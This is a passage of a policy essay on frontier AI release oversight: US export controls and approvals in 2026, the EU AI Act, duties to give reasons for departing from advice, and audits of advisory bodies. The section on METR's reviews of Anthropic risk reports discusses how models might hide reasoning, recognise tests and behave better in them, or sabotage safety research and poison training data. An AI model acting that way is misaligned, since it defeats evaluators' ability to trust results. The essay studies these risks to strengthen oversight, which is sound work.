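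The legal basis is also unsettled. Export controls regulate the movement of goods, software and technical information across borders, but Fable's weights stayed in the United States and foreign customers used the model over the internet. Reddie argues that it is no longer clear what counts as an export. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute to create it, with a transparent process and decisions based on technical facts.

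### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, the government asked OpenAI to restrict a model before its launch. Stan (2026) called this the first such request to an American AI company in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. The request came out of conversations with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Sam Altman reportedly told staff on 24 June that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period".

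Two days later, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirmed that the company was limiting the launch at the government's request. It described the partners as a small group "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI has not publicly explained whether it only shared the list of partners or also asked the government to approve each one. Bloomberg reported that there were 20 partners, according to The Stack.

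OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the series' three models, was below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The model had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some components of an attack, but had not built a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI accepted the delay as the best route to a wide release, but objected to making this kind of process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders.

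OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reported, citing Axios, that the government had agreed to the release after its testing centre ran more tests. OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions on the spot. The review sounds useful because the testers could question people who knew the model well and settle problems quickly.

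There is little public evidence about the approval. *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026), an AFP report published by Geo News, attributes Axios' account to one source familiar with the situation, and AFP was still seeking comment from OpenAI, the White House and Commerce. OpenAI's post is good evidence that the government requested the restriction, but there is much less evidence about who lifted it, what the tests found, or whether the results changed anyone's mind.

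### How a voluntary review becomes permission

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, OpenAI had formal authority to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but the government had at least some of the real authority, because it could make the company worse off for refusing.

Suppose that waiting for the government costs a developer 1 unit, and that a sudden suspension after launch would cost it 10. The developer is better off waiting if it thinks that refusing would raise the chance of a suspension by more than 10 percentage points. More generally, waiting is better when the increase in that chance exceeds the cost of waiting divided by the cost of a suspension. Officials therefore don't need an explicit threat or a strong legal case to persuade a developer to wait. A company might eventually defeat a suspension in court, but it would lose customers in the meantime, and it had just watched Anthropic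 disable two models within hours.

Critics on both the left and the right reached this conclusion. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the process is voluntary in name only and treats the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to other developers. The Center also objects that Congress never authorised such a system. On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, described the order as an involuntary preapproval scheme in practice.

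The evidence about OpenAI's motives is circumstantial. OpenAI may have wanted good relations with the government for other reasons, and it was helping officials design the permanent process. But its statement that a limited preview was the strongest path to a wide release suggests it expected more trouble without the preview.

This kind of permission is also less predictable than a licence. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a one-page voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord's "self-policing" with the government scrutiny Trump had ordered in June. In December, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. A developer planning a 2027 launch therefore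 can't easily tell whether officials will leave the decision to the company or ask it to wait.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said the agencies had finished the framework by the order's 1 August deadline, and it briefed companies on 4 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that briefing. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian article that relays Axios, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Both reports could be true if the companies saw a draft but not the final text.

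The order outlines the process, but the White House withheld the criteria for covered models and the method for testing them. It planned to share these only with developers and researchers who needed them. Outsiders also don't know whether the framework requires the agencies to share their findings with the developer, or what happens if the two sides disagree.

The government has a good reason to keep the benchmark secret. Developers who knew the exact tasks could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers might learn which weaknesses the government considers most serious. This doesn't justify withholding the rules on deadlines, eligibility or appeals. The order classifies the benchmarking process but does not require secrecy for the whole framework. According to tportal, a White House official said that the administration would not necessarily publish something just because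 it was unclassified.

Secrecy may also favour large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. These developers especially need to know the rules in advance because they cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. Semafor similarly pointed out that any company that missed the briefing would have to decide whether to join a process it had not seen.

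Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the records under freedom of information law and then sued. The government handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, stressed that the disclosure was "very" partial. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, and no public version is known to have appeared by early December. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could keep the UK's testers from accessing American models before release.

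### Voluntary testing in the United States and Britain

The US government was testing models before the order. In August 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover all frontier developers. NIST's testing centre reviewed the models, and the companies decided what to do. The centre has since changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

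The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but it is not a regulator and cannot approve or stop a release. Developers give it access voluntarily and don't have to explain why if they reject its findings. In late 2024, it and its US counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published reports on both. Publishing its findings gives the institute some influence, because customers and journalists can compare them with what the developer did.

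A similar test can carry more weight in the US than in Britain. The US centre belongs to the department that suspended Fable 5, so developers have reason to worry about what might follow a bad result. The British institute is not backed by a comparable order and relies more on persuasion. Developers may be more candid with British testers because they have less to fear from revealing a weakness, but they can also ignore the findings more easily.

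### The EU AI Act

The European Union has a clearer legal route from a technical finding to a restriction. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks from the most capable models that could affect the whole EU market. The law presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. These providers must notify the European Commission, evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they do not need the Commission's approval before launch.

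Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk. In the alert, the panel must set out the facts and its reasons. The Commission selects the members of this advisory panel, but the Act requires them to be independent of AI providers.

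After an alert, the Commission may investigate. The AI Office can request documents and, under Article 92, evaluate the model itself or have the Commission appoint outside experts to do so. The Commission can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Under the voluntary agreements, by contrast, a developer can decline.

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them legally binding. Fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is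 higher.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, so there is little experience to judge them by. When it takes a measure against a model, it must give the provider its reasons. Article 90 lets the panel's experts send the Commission an alert, but it does not require the Commission to act on the alert or to tell the panel why it did not.

| Arrangement | Who reviews | Who decides | Must the decision-maker answer the reviewers? |
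|---|---|---|---|
| US framework under Order 14409 | Federal agencies, with a threshold set by the NSA director | Formally, the developer | Not under the order; the framework is unpublished |
| US testing agreements | NIST's testing centre | The developer | No known duty |
| US export controls, as used on Fable 5 | Officials in the administration | The Commerce Department | No known duty |
| UK voluntary tests | The AI Security Institute | The developer | No |
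| EU AI Act | The scientific panel, the AI Office and appointed experts | The developer at launch; the Commission can restrict the model | Article 90 does not require a reply to the panel; the provider receives grounds for any measure |

### What governments know and whom they answer to

Governments know things about security that developers don't. An intelligence agency may know which software flaws a hostile state is using, or which hospitals and power companies have not repaired them. Two models with the same test score could pose different risks depending on those facts. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* presents the planned government benchmark as the basis for a workable mandatory system, even though the order rules out such a system.

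The Fable 5 case only weakly supports this argument. The known trigger was a report from Amazon, and Anthropic said the weaknesses were neither new nor difficult for other models to find. Officials may also have had secret information, but nobody outside the government can check. The government could make better use of what it knows by telling the developer, under confidentiality rules, which ability is worrying and which systems are exposed, so that the developer could test a specific repair.

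A government also has a stronger claim than a company to decide what risks the public should bear. People who never use a model can be harmed by an attack it makes possible, and they have no say over the developer's executives. They can vote against a government, and their representatives can question its officials. But voters and legislators need to know what the government decided to hold it accountable, and they have little to question if it sends an unpublished letter or gives its approval in private.

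### Political favour, delay and weak capacity

A government that controls access to new models can reward its friends and punish its critics. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or holding back a product while they approve a competitor's. Its concern about Anthropic has a factual basis, because the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026. That label is usually reserved for foreign adversaries, and the two sides were still in court when Commerce suspended Fable 5. This doesn't prove that the suspension was political, and the Center accepts that the government's action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

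Defenders of government review can answer that the danger of favouritism is a reason to limit the power rather than abolish it. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overturn them. That would clearly improve on the present system, in which officials can use much the same power through informal requests. An administration could still put political pressure on a company by threatening its contracts.

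Developers object most readily to the delay that review would cause. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. In July, NIST's testers judged GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. By that estimate, a 30-day review would shorten the American lead in public release by about a sixth.

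American developers can work on their next model while the government examines the last, so a fixed review period does not have to set them back another month with every model. They can also keep using the finished model internally. Customers do lose out by waiting, but a staged release can give cyber defenders access first, as the government did when it restored Mythos 5 to selected organisations. Twenty partners are still a tiny fraction of the organisations that need protection, so there is a strong case for keeping the review period short and publishing its deadline.

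The government may also lack the capacity to do the job well. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report in Spanish, puts the US testing centre's annual budget at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had lost staff and had no permanent head, and in August Congress had begun asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing reports on AI systems. Testers short of money and staff may miss a subtle danger, take too long over a simple case, or rely on the developer to interpret its own results.

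More money would help, and OpenAI itself has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support. The government could also hire outside evaluators, as the EU law allows, or use its limited staff to check the developer's strongest claims instead of repeating every test. But building a competent team would take time, and developers are already releasing models that need review. Until then, automatically blocking every model without a completed government review could keep models off the market just because there are too few testers, and automatically allowing release could let dangers go undetected for the same reason.

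## Requiring reasons for departing from advice

Under most of the arrangements described so far, an executive or official can reject a reviewer's finding without saying why. A duty to give reasons leaves the decision with that person but requires them to explain any departure from the finding, usually in writing.

The duty to give reasons has four steps. Reviewers put their advice in a dated document, so nobody can later describe it as milder than it was. The decision-maker accepts the advice or departs from it, in whole or in part. A decision-maker who departs from it must give reasons by a set time, preferably before the release, because a company that writes its reasons after the launch is mostly defending what it has already done. Someone else then examines the reasons and can respond if they are weak.

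Having to write down the reasons for departing from advice should discourage some departures that rest on wishful thinking. Sound evidence, such as a test of the version on sale, is quick to set out, but a general feeling that the reviewers are too gloomy seems unconvincing once written down. The requirement is unlikely to deter many of these departures, though, if nobody reads the explanations.

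### Who reads the reasons

If the reasons only go into a company's files, the first outsider to read them may be an investigator after an accident. That possibility might make an executive more careful, but it might also lead the company's lawyers to word the reasons so that the company avoids admitting anything.

A board can act before the release if it gets the reasons in time. It can see confidential evidence and reverse the decision, but its members often rely for information on the executives who made it and may share their interest in the launch. A regulator has no such interest, and can compare explanations from several companies and ask for more. It needs technical staff to do this well and legal powers in case a company refuses to answer.

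A court can set a decision aside, but usually only after a lawsuit that takes months or years. Judges also tend to examine whether the reasoning is adequate rather than whether the decision was right. The public has the least formal power but the widest expertise, since any researcher can check a published argument. But publication encourages companies to write for journalists and customers, so the public version may be less frank than one for the board. A company can reduce this problem by giving the board the full reasons and publishing a version that marks what was left out.

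### Four legal models

Legislators have written this duty into quite different areas of law.

| Law | Adviser | What the decision-maker must explain | Deadline | Who can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 726/2004, Article 10 | European Medicines Agency | Any difference between the European Commission's draft decision on a medicine and the agency's opinion, in detail | With the draft decision, which is due within 15 days of the opinion | Member states' representatives, who examine the draft; later, the EU courts |
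| US Clean Air Act, section 307(d) | Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee | Any important difference between a proposed air standard and the committee's recommendations | With the proposed standard | Anyone, through public comments; later, a federal appeals court |
| US law on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1988, since amended) | The board, which advises on safety at nuclear weapons sites | Whether the energy secretary accepts or rejects each recommendation, with the secretary's views | 45 days, or up to 90 if the board agrees | The board, Congress and the public |
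| UK Climate Change Act 2008 | Climate Change Committee | Why a carbon budget, a five-year limit on emissions, differs from the recommended level | 15 October for a separate yearly reply to the committee's progress report | Parliament, which must approve each budget |

None of these advisers has a veto. The European and American air rules require the reasons to accompany a draft, so other people can object before the decision is final. The Climate Change Act has the clearest test for when reasons are due, because anyone can see whether two emissions limits differ. Under the Clean Air Act, people can argue about whether a difference is "important". Advice on AI often has the same problem. A company can claim to have followed a recommendation for "stronger safeguards" after almost any change, so reviewers should say which safeguard they mean and how well it has to work.

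The nuclear model is the closest to an AI release, because the Department of Energy owns the sites whose safety the board reviews. The secretary must answer every recommendation, including those the department accepts, so nobody first has to establish whether the department departed from the advice. If the secretary rejects a recommendation, the board must reaffirm or revise it. The secretary then makes a final decision within 30 days, publishes it with reasons and reports to Congress. This second round lets the people who know the evidence best point out a weak answer before the decision is final.

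### What the courts have required

The strictest statement of the duty comes from *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Farmers gave animals the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster, and Denmark banned this use because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people. In 1998 an EU scientific committee concluded that the practice posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, but the Council of the EU still banned it across the Union.

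The EU's Court of First Instance held that the opinion did not bind the Council, but that the Council had to give specific reasons for departing from it and compare its own findings with the committee's. Its reasoning had to be at a scientific level "at least commensurate" with that of the opinion. It could base those reasons on a further opinion from the same committee, other evidence of at least equal weight, or parts of the original opinion that it did not dispute. The court noted that the experts had scientific legitimacy but neither democratic legitimacy nor political responsibility. It upheld the ban because the Council had relied on parts of the committee's own analysis and on reports from other expert bodies.

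The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did less well in *American Farm Bureau Federation v EPA* (2009). In 2006 it had kept the annual limit for fine particles in the air at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, although its scientific advisers had recommended 13 to 14. A federal appeals court in Washington found that the agency had not adequately explained why 15 would protect people from short-term exposure, or how it would protect children and other vulnerable groups. The court ordered the EPA to reconsider the limit but left it in force. The EPA lowered it to 12 in December 2012, nearly four years after the ruling. AI developers replace their leading models much faster than that, so a similar remedy would come too late for a release decision.

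The judges in these cases left the scientific decisions to the authorities. The European court did not decide whether virginiamycin had made anyone ill, and the American court neither found that 15 was unsafe nor ordered the EPA to adopt its advisers' range. In *Pfizer*, the Council had departed from advice to be more cautious, so the case does not settle how a court would treat an institution that overrode a warning. Both cases concerned public authorities, and neither creates a duty for a private company that decides on its own product.

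A later case, *Mississippi v EPA* (2013), shows why reviewers need to separate findings from value judgements. The EPA had set the health limit for ozone at 0.075 parts per million, above the 0.060 to 0.070 that its advisers recommended. The same appeals court upheld this limit, partly because the advisers had not made clear whether they thought ozone at 0.070 would harm people or preferred a wider margin of safety. The agency would have needed scientific reasons to reject a finding of harm, but it could reject a preference for a wider margin on policy grounds.

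### Empty explanations

A decision-maker can also comply with the duty while explaining almost nothing. Under a long-standing "comply or explain" rule, British listed companies may depart from the national corporate governance code if they tell shareholders why. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004 in *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2010). Compliance rose, but companies that departed from the code often gave standard, uninformative explanations. The rule relied on shareholders to challenge these explanations, and the results suggest that many did not.

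The problem extended beyond Britain. The European Commission's 2011 green paper on corporate governance cited an EU-wide study that found companies gave insufficient explanations for over 60% of departures. Some said only that they had departed.

It is also not a good idea to discourage every departure. In a related paper, *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All* (2007), Arcot and Bruno found that companies with genuine reasons for departing performed better than all the others, including those that followed the whole code. This is a correlation, and it may arise because well-run companies write better explanations. It still suggests that shareholders who only count departures will penalise some sensible ones.

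Corporate governance codes deal with matters such as how many independent directors a board has, so a weak explanation may not worry shareholders much. Readers would probably care more about why a company had released a dangerous model, but AI companies could easily give equally weak explanations, with phrases such as "after careful consideration of all available evidence". A simple check is whether the explanation would still make sense with another model's name in it. A reader who finds an explanation that fails this check needs the power to send it back before the launch.

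### Softened advice

The opposite risk is that reviewers recommend only what the company seems ready to accept, to avoid a published dispute over every rejected recommendation. The record would then show perfect agreement, although the company may never have received the advice it needed. Charnock and colleagues warn that fear of legal action can also lead evaluators to soften their conclusions.

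Negotiation over a draft makes this harder to detect. A developer may correct a factual mistake, supply missing evidence or persuade the reviewer to drop a valid criticism, and in each case the final review has one fewer objection. Reviewers can address this by publishing the first version with the final one. They can also list what they changed and why.

Published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show both the problem and this solution.

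### METR's reviews of Anthropic

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed whether the company's deployed models might act on their own in harmful ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one internal and one by METR.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed the risk was low but disputed some of Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. The reviewers replied that a model might pursue a bad goal, or recognise a test, almost by instinct and so without writing anything down. They also thought Anthropic had not shown how complicated it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison a later model's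 training data.

The review changed Anthropic's evidence as well as its wording. The reviewers sent the company a list of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not penalised the model for writing down suspicious thoughts. Such a penalty could teach a model to hide them. Anthropic first replied that the pressure on the model's written reasoning had been negligible. When the reviewers asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

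An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine and three. The reviewers called an issue "significant" if it added real uncertainty to a claim without overturning the main conclusion. They reported that Anthropic had addressed many of their points. But they did not publish the earlier draft or list the dropped issues, so readers cannot check whether they dropped each one because the report had improved.

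The next review was easier to check. In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of both the original and the revised sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, and recommended that readers use the review of the original. An appendix listed the two significant and six minor issues that the reviewers had removed after Anthropic revised the report. For example, the original report had argued that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The reviewers had objected that such goals could also come from earlier stages of training.

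Two major disagreements remained. The reviewers thought Opus 4.6 might recognise artificial tests and behave better in them, which would weaken Anthropic's evidence that the model had no dangerous goals. They also thought the report gave too little evidence about the limits of what the model could do on its own. For this, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

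The survey was weaker than this suggests. Three of the 16 had first said that such a replacement was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reported that one of them had never directly answered the question, although Anthropic had counted that employee as a no in its February 2026 risk report. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50%", so the risk could have been substantial even if all 16 had chosen it. The reviewers suggested adding an option below 1%.

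In the summary of its original May review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. The reviewers would probably have disagreed with the claim on that evidence alone, but they agreed with it because of METR's own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that it was automating a field of research. A model has no record of public use before its release, so Anthropic would have needed better evidence if reviewers had examined this argument before the launch.

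Anthropic answered the reviews by supplying information privately and revising its reports. METR expected it to correct the account of the survey, for instance. The lists of removed issues show what changed, but not why Anthropic left other criticisms unanswered. METR had recommended, for example, that Anthropic monitor nearly all use of its coding tool, Claude Code, up from 10%. Under a duty to give reasons, the company would have to say whether it planned to follow the recommendation and, if not, why.

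Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of both 2026 reviews. It didn't, and the reviewers rephrased only one minor point in March to protect confidential information. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto. A reviewer that knows the company can suppress the whole review has a reason to soften its criticism, even if the company never uses that power.

### The EU Code of Practice and GovAI's response report

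The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that helps developers show they comply with the EU AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory sends the AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, and name foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how the company decided to go ahead, and whether and how independent external evaluators influenced the decision. As Charnock and colleagues note, signatories also commit to having qualified outsiders conduct evaluations, although the code allows some exceptions.

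These requirements cover much of what a good statement of reasons needs, and the statement goes to the AI Office, which has legal powers. But while the company must explain why it is going ahead, it isn't clearly required to answer each finding it rejects. If the AI Office were lenient, a company could satisfy it by saying that it had considered its evaluators' input. The AI Office could prevent this by asking companies to list the evaluators' recommendations and reply to each.

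Charnock and colleagues propose something close to that list. After evaluators publish their findings, the developer would publish a report stating which recommendations it will adopt, how and when it will adopt them, and why it is declining the others. It would then publish regular progress updates. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that the report could name the person responsible for each change, and that evaluators could later check whether the changes worked.

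This proposal was designed for continuous reviews of a company's internal systems. For a public release, the company should publish its reply to any serious objection before the launch, even if the full plan comes later. The nuclear board's 45 days would be a long wait, but a developer can shorten it by writing its reasons sooner. A company that decides to hold back its own model could give much shorter reasons, since it bears most of the loss from waiting.

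### A model statement

Suppose a company called Larkfield wants to release a model called Heron 2 against part of its reviewers' advice. It might publish this:

> We will offer Heron 2 to all paying customers from 19 May, although our review panel's report of 2 May advised us to admit only vetted security firms. The panel found that Heron 2 wrote a working attack in 14 of 40 tests, and concluded that a general release would give unskilled attackers substantial help. We accept the test result, but reject the conclusion for the version we are releasing. In all 14 cases, the model ran its code and corrected the errors, but the public version cannot run code. Two engineers from outside the launch team repeated the tests on the public version, and it succeeded once. With only 40 tests, its true success rate could still be as high as 13%. The panel thinks this is too little evidence, and we attach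 its reply. Some customers may still get help with attacks. We made a value judgement to accept this risk because small organisations need help to repair their software now. We have not counted our own revenue as a public benefit. We will keep code execution off, monitor all security-related requests and review flagged accounts within 24 hours. We will return to vetted access within one day if the model succeeds in more than 10 of 200 new tests, which the panel will finish by 2 June, or if we confirm a serious attack that depended on the model. The chief executive has signed this statement, and the board received it on 12 May.

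The statement is specific enough for a critic to find its weak point, which a vaguer statement would have hidden. A critic could point out that customers can run the code on their own computers and paste the errors back into the chat, so the missing tool may protect the public less than Larkfield thinks. The board could then ask for a test of this workaround before 19 May.

Larkfield also answers the question that its reviewers asked. The FDA, by contrast, approved aducanumab on a ground it had not put to its advisers for a vote. Keeping the value judgement apart from the evidence lets readers accept one and dispute the other. The last part states a condition under which the decision expires. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends this, arguing that a developer should explain what behaviour would invalidate its safety argument, especially as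 it may be trying to build abilities that would undermine it.

### Classified and hazardous details

Some reasons are dangerous to publish. If Larkfield named the software flaws in its tests, attackers could exploit the ones not yet fixed. The usual solution is to write a full version for people cleared to read it and a public version without the dangerous passages. Similarly, the law on the nuclear safety board exempts classified information from its publication requirements but still requires the secretary to answer the board.

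Someone outside the company then needs to compare the two versions. For the 2025 pilot, METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any removed passage affected the reviewers' disagreements with the report. The reviewers found the redactions reasonable. They also asked Anthropic to summarise some of the hidden information about how its models differed in capability, and it did.

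The same test found small faults in 2026 that readers could not have discovered themselves. Anthropic had made five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report and attributed four of them to intellectual property. METR noted that one of the four covered commercially sensitive material but no intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have published part of another redacted passage with little downside.

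Anthropic marked each omission where it occurred, so readers know the rest of the text is complete. Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's later *Frontier Risk Report* left out some supporting context without marking each place. They recommend that evaluators say whether redactions affect their conclusions, and that companies have no right to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. In exceptional cases, they would let evaluators send a largely unredacted report to a government body.

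Secrecy should also end when the danger does. Larkfield could publish the details of a software flaw once most users had installed the fix. Classified information may have to stay secret for longer, but a government can still disclose that it overrode its reviewers, say who made that decision, and name the security-cleared body that has read the reasons. The US framework for testing frontier models is still unpublished, so outsiders don't know whether it requires even these disclosures.

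## Auditing the advisory bodies

A duty to give reasons for departing from advice helps only if the advice was honest. A subsidiary advisory body depends on the decision-maker it advises, who can influence the advice before it is written. An executive or minister who wants a mild report can appoint members who are unlikely to object, keep the budget too small for difficult tests, ask a narrow question, withhold a transcript or delay publication until after the launch. The decision-maker can then follow the advice and have no departure to explain.

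Some decision-makers already have this kind of control. The FDA writes the questions for its committees and adds temporary members, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of the company's leaders. That doesn't prove that anyone has distorted the advice, but outsiders can't easily tell an honest body from a compliant one. Someone independent of both the decision-maker and the advisers needs to check how the body works.

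### Checking procedure without repeating the science

Suppose a testing team reports that a model failed 38 of 40 attack tasks. A second team could repeat the tests, but it would need the model, the tasks and perhaps weeks of work. An auditor of procedure would instead ask who chose the 40 tasks, whether they chose them before seeing any results, how long the testers had, whether any of them disagreed with the report, and who saw the draft. This takes fewer specialists, but the auditor needs records that the advisory body may prefer to keep private.

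A careful procedure can still produce a wrong answer, and a body that expects an audit can learn to keep tidy records. If the records look suspicious, the auditor can ask independent testers to repeat a few of the tests. But an auditor who makes scientific judgements about the model becomes another adviser, whose work would also need to be checked.

### The review of the climate panel

In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, founded by national science academies, audited the procedures of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The panel assesses climate research for governments, which elect its leaders, fund it and approve its summaries line by line. The UN secretary-general and the panel's chair requested the audit after the panel admitted that its 2007 report was wrong to claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035.

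A committee of 12, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, studied the panel's rules, interviewed people inside and outside it, and circulated a questionnaire. It did not reassess the climate science. *Climate Change Assessments* (2010) concluded that the process had worked well overall but that the panel's management needed fundamental reform. The panel had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders and authors. One of its summaries assigned "high confidence" to statements with little evidence behind them. Reviewers had questioned the glacier claim before publication, but the authors had not dealt with their comments properly. The committee could therefore show how the mistake had survived review without having to research glaciers itself.

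By the end of 2011, the panel had adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, a procedure for correcting errors and new guidance on uncertainty, and had set up an executive committee to act between full meetings. The reviewers had wanted the committee to include three independent members, some of them from outside climate science, but the panel filled it with its own office-holders.

### The audit of EPA appointments

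The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) neither appoints nor pays it. For *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019), GAO auditors checked the EPA's appointment records from October 2016 to March 2018 against its own procedure. They also examined 74 financial disclosure forms from committee members.

The agency followed most of its procedure but skipped an important step when it appointed 20 members to the Science Advisory Board and the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee. The files did not show why the staff had proposed particular candidates, so nobody could check whether the agency's leaders had passed over better-qualified people. On 17 of the 74 disclosure forms, no ethics official had signed to confirm that the member complied with the rules. GAO recommended that the agency document the staff's reasons and check the quality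 of its ethics reviews.

In March 2021 the agency's new head, Michael Regan, dismissed the members of both committees and invited them to reapply. He cited GAO's findings, although he may also have wanted different advisers. In January 2025 the next administration dismissed the members of both committees again. Even after an audit exposes a bad appointment process, a later government can still replace the members.

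GAO mainly checked whether the agency had followed its procedure, but the rules can also be at fault. In October 2017 the agency barred scientists who held its research grants from serving on its committees, which excluded many academics but not experts employed by the industries it regulated. Courts overturned the policy in 2020, partly because the agency had not properly explained it. An auditor who checked only for compliance could have approved every appointment made under that policy.

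### Seven steps of an audit

An auditor of an AI advisory body could work through these steps.

| Step | Evidence the auditor needs | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments and conflicts of interest | Shortlists, reasons for each choice and removal, signed financial disclosures, a record of who stepped aside from which review | The decision-maker picks or removes members for their likely conclusions; a member reviews a company in which they have a financial interest |
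| Funding | Budgets requested and received, fees, contracts and job offers | The decision-maker can cut funding in response to a finding; the body can't afford the tests its role requires |
| Access | Every request for a model, document or interview, with the reply and the date | Reviewers did without something they needed and did not disclose this |
| Methods | Dated test plans and thresholds, and results from every test, including abandoned ones | Reviewers changed a test or threshold after seeing the results, without a good reason |
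| Dissent | Members' own written views, minutes and private interviews | The final report omits a serious objection; someone suffers for having raised one |
| Changes between draft and final findings | Every version, with comments from the decision-maker and the developer | A finding becomes milder although nobody supplied new evidence or a better argument |
| Past advice | A list of all recommendations, with the replies and later checks | The decision-maker ignored advice without answering it, or claims to have adopted it but can't show the change |

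The private interviews matter because pressure may leave no written record. A minister can phone the head of a testing body, and an employee may mention the call only if their manager is not in the room.

The auditor should choose which reviews to examine from a complete list. If one review in ten contained an improper change, a random sample of 20 would include at least one such review about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰), compared with 41% for a sample of five. These figures don't apply if the advisory body picks the sample. If a body produces only a few reviews a year, the auditor can check them all.

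### The US testing centre

The US government's testing centre, known as CAISI for most of 2026 and now as CAISSI, would fail or struggle with several of these steps. It is a subsidiary advisory body because the government created it, funds it and appoints its director. Much of what outsiders know about its recent troubles comes from unnamed sources.

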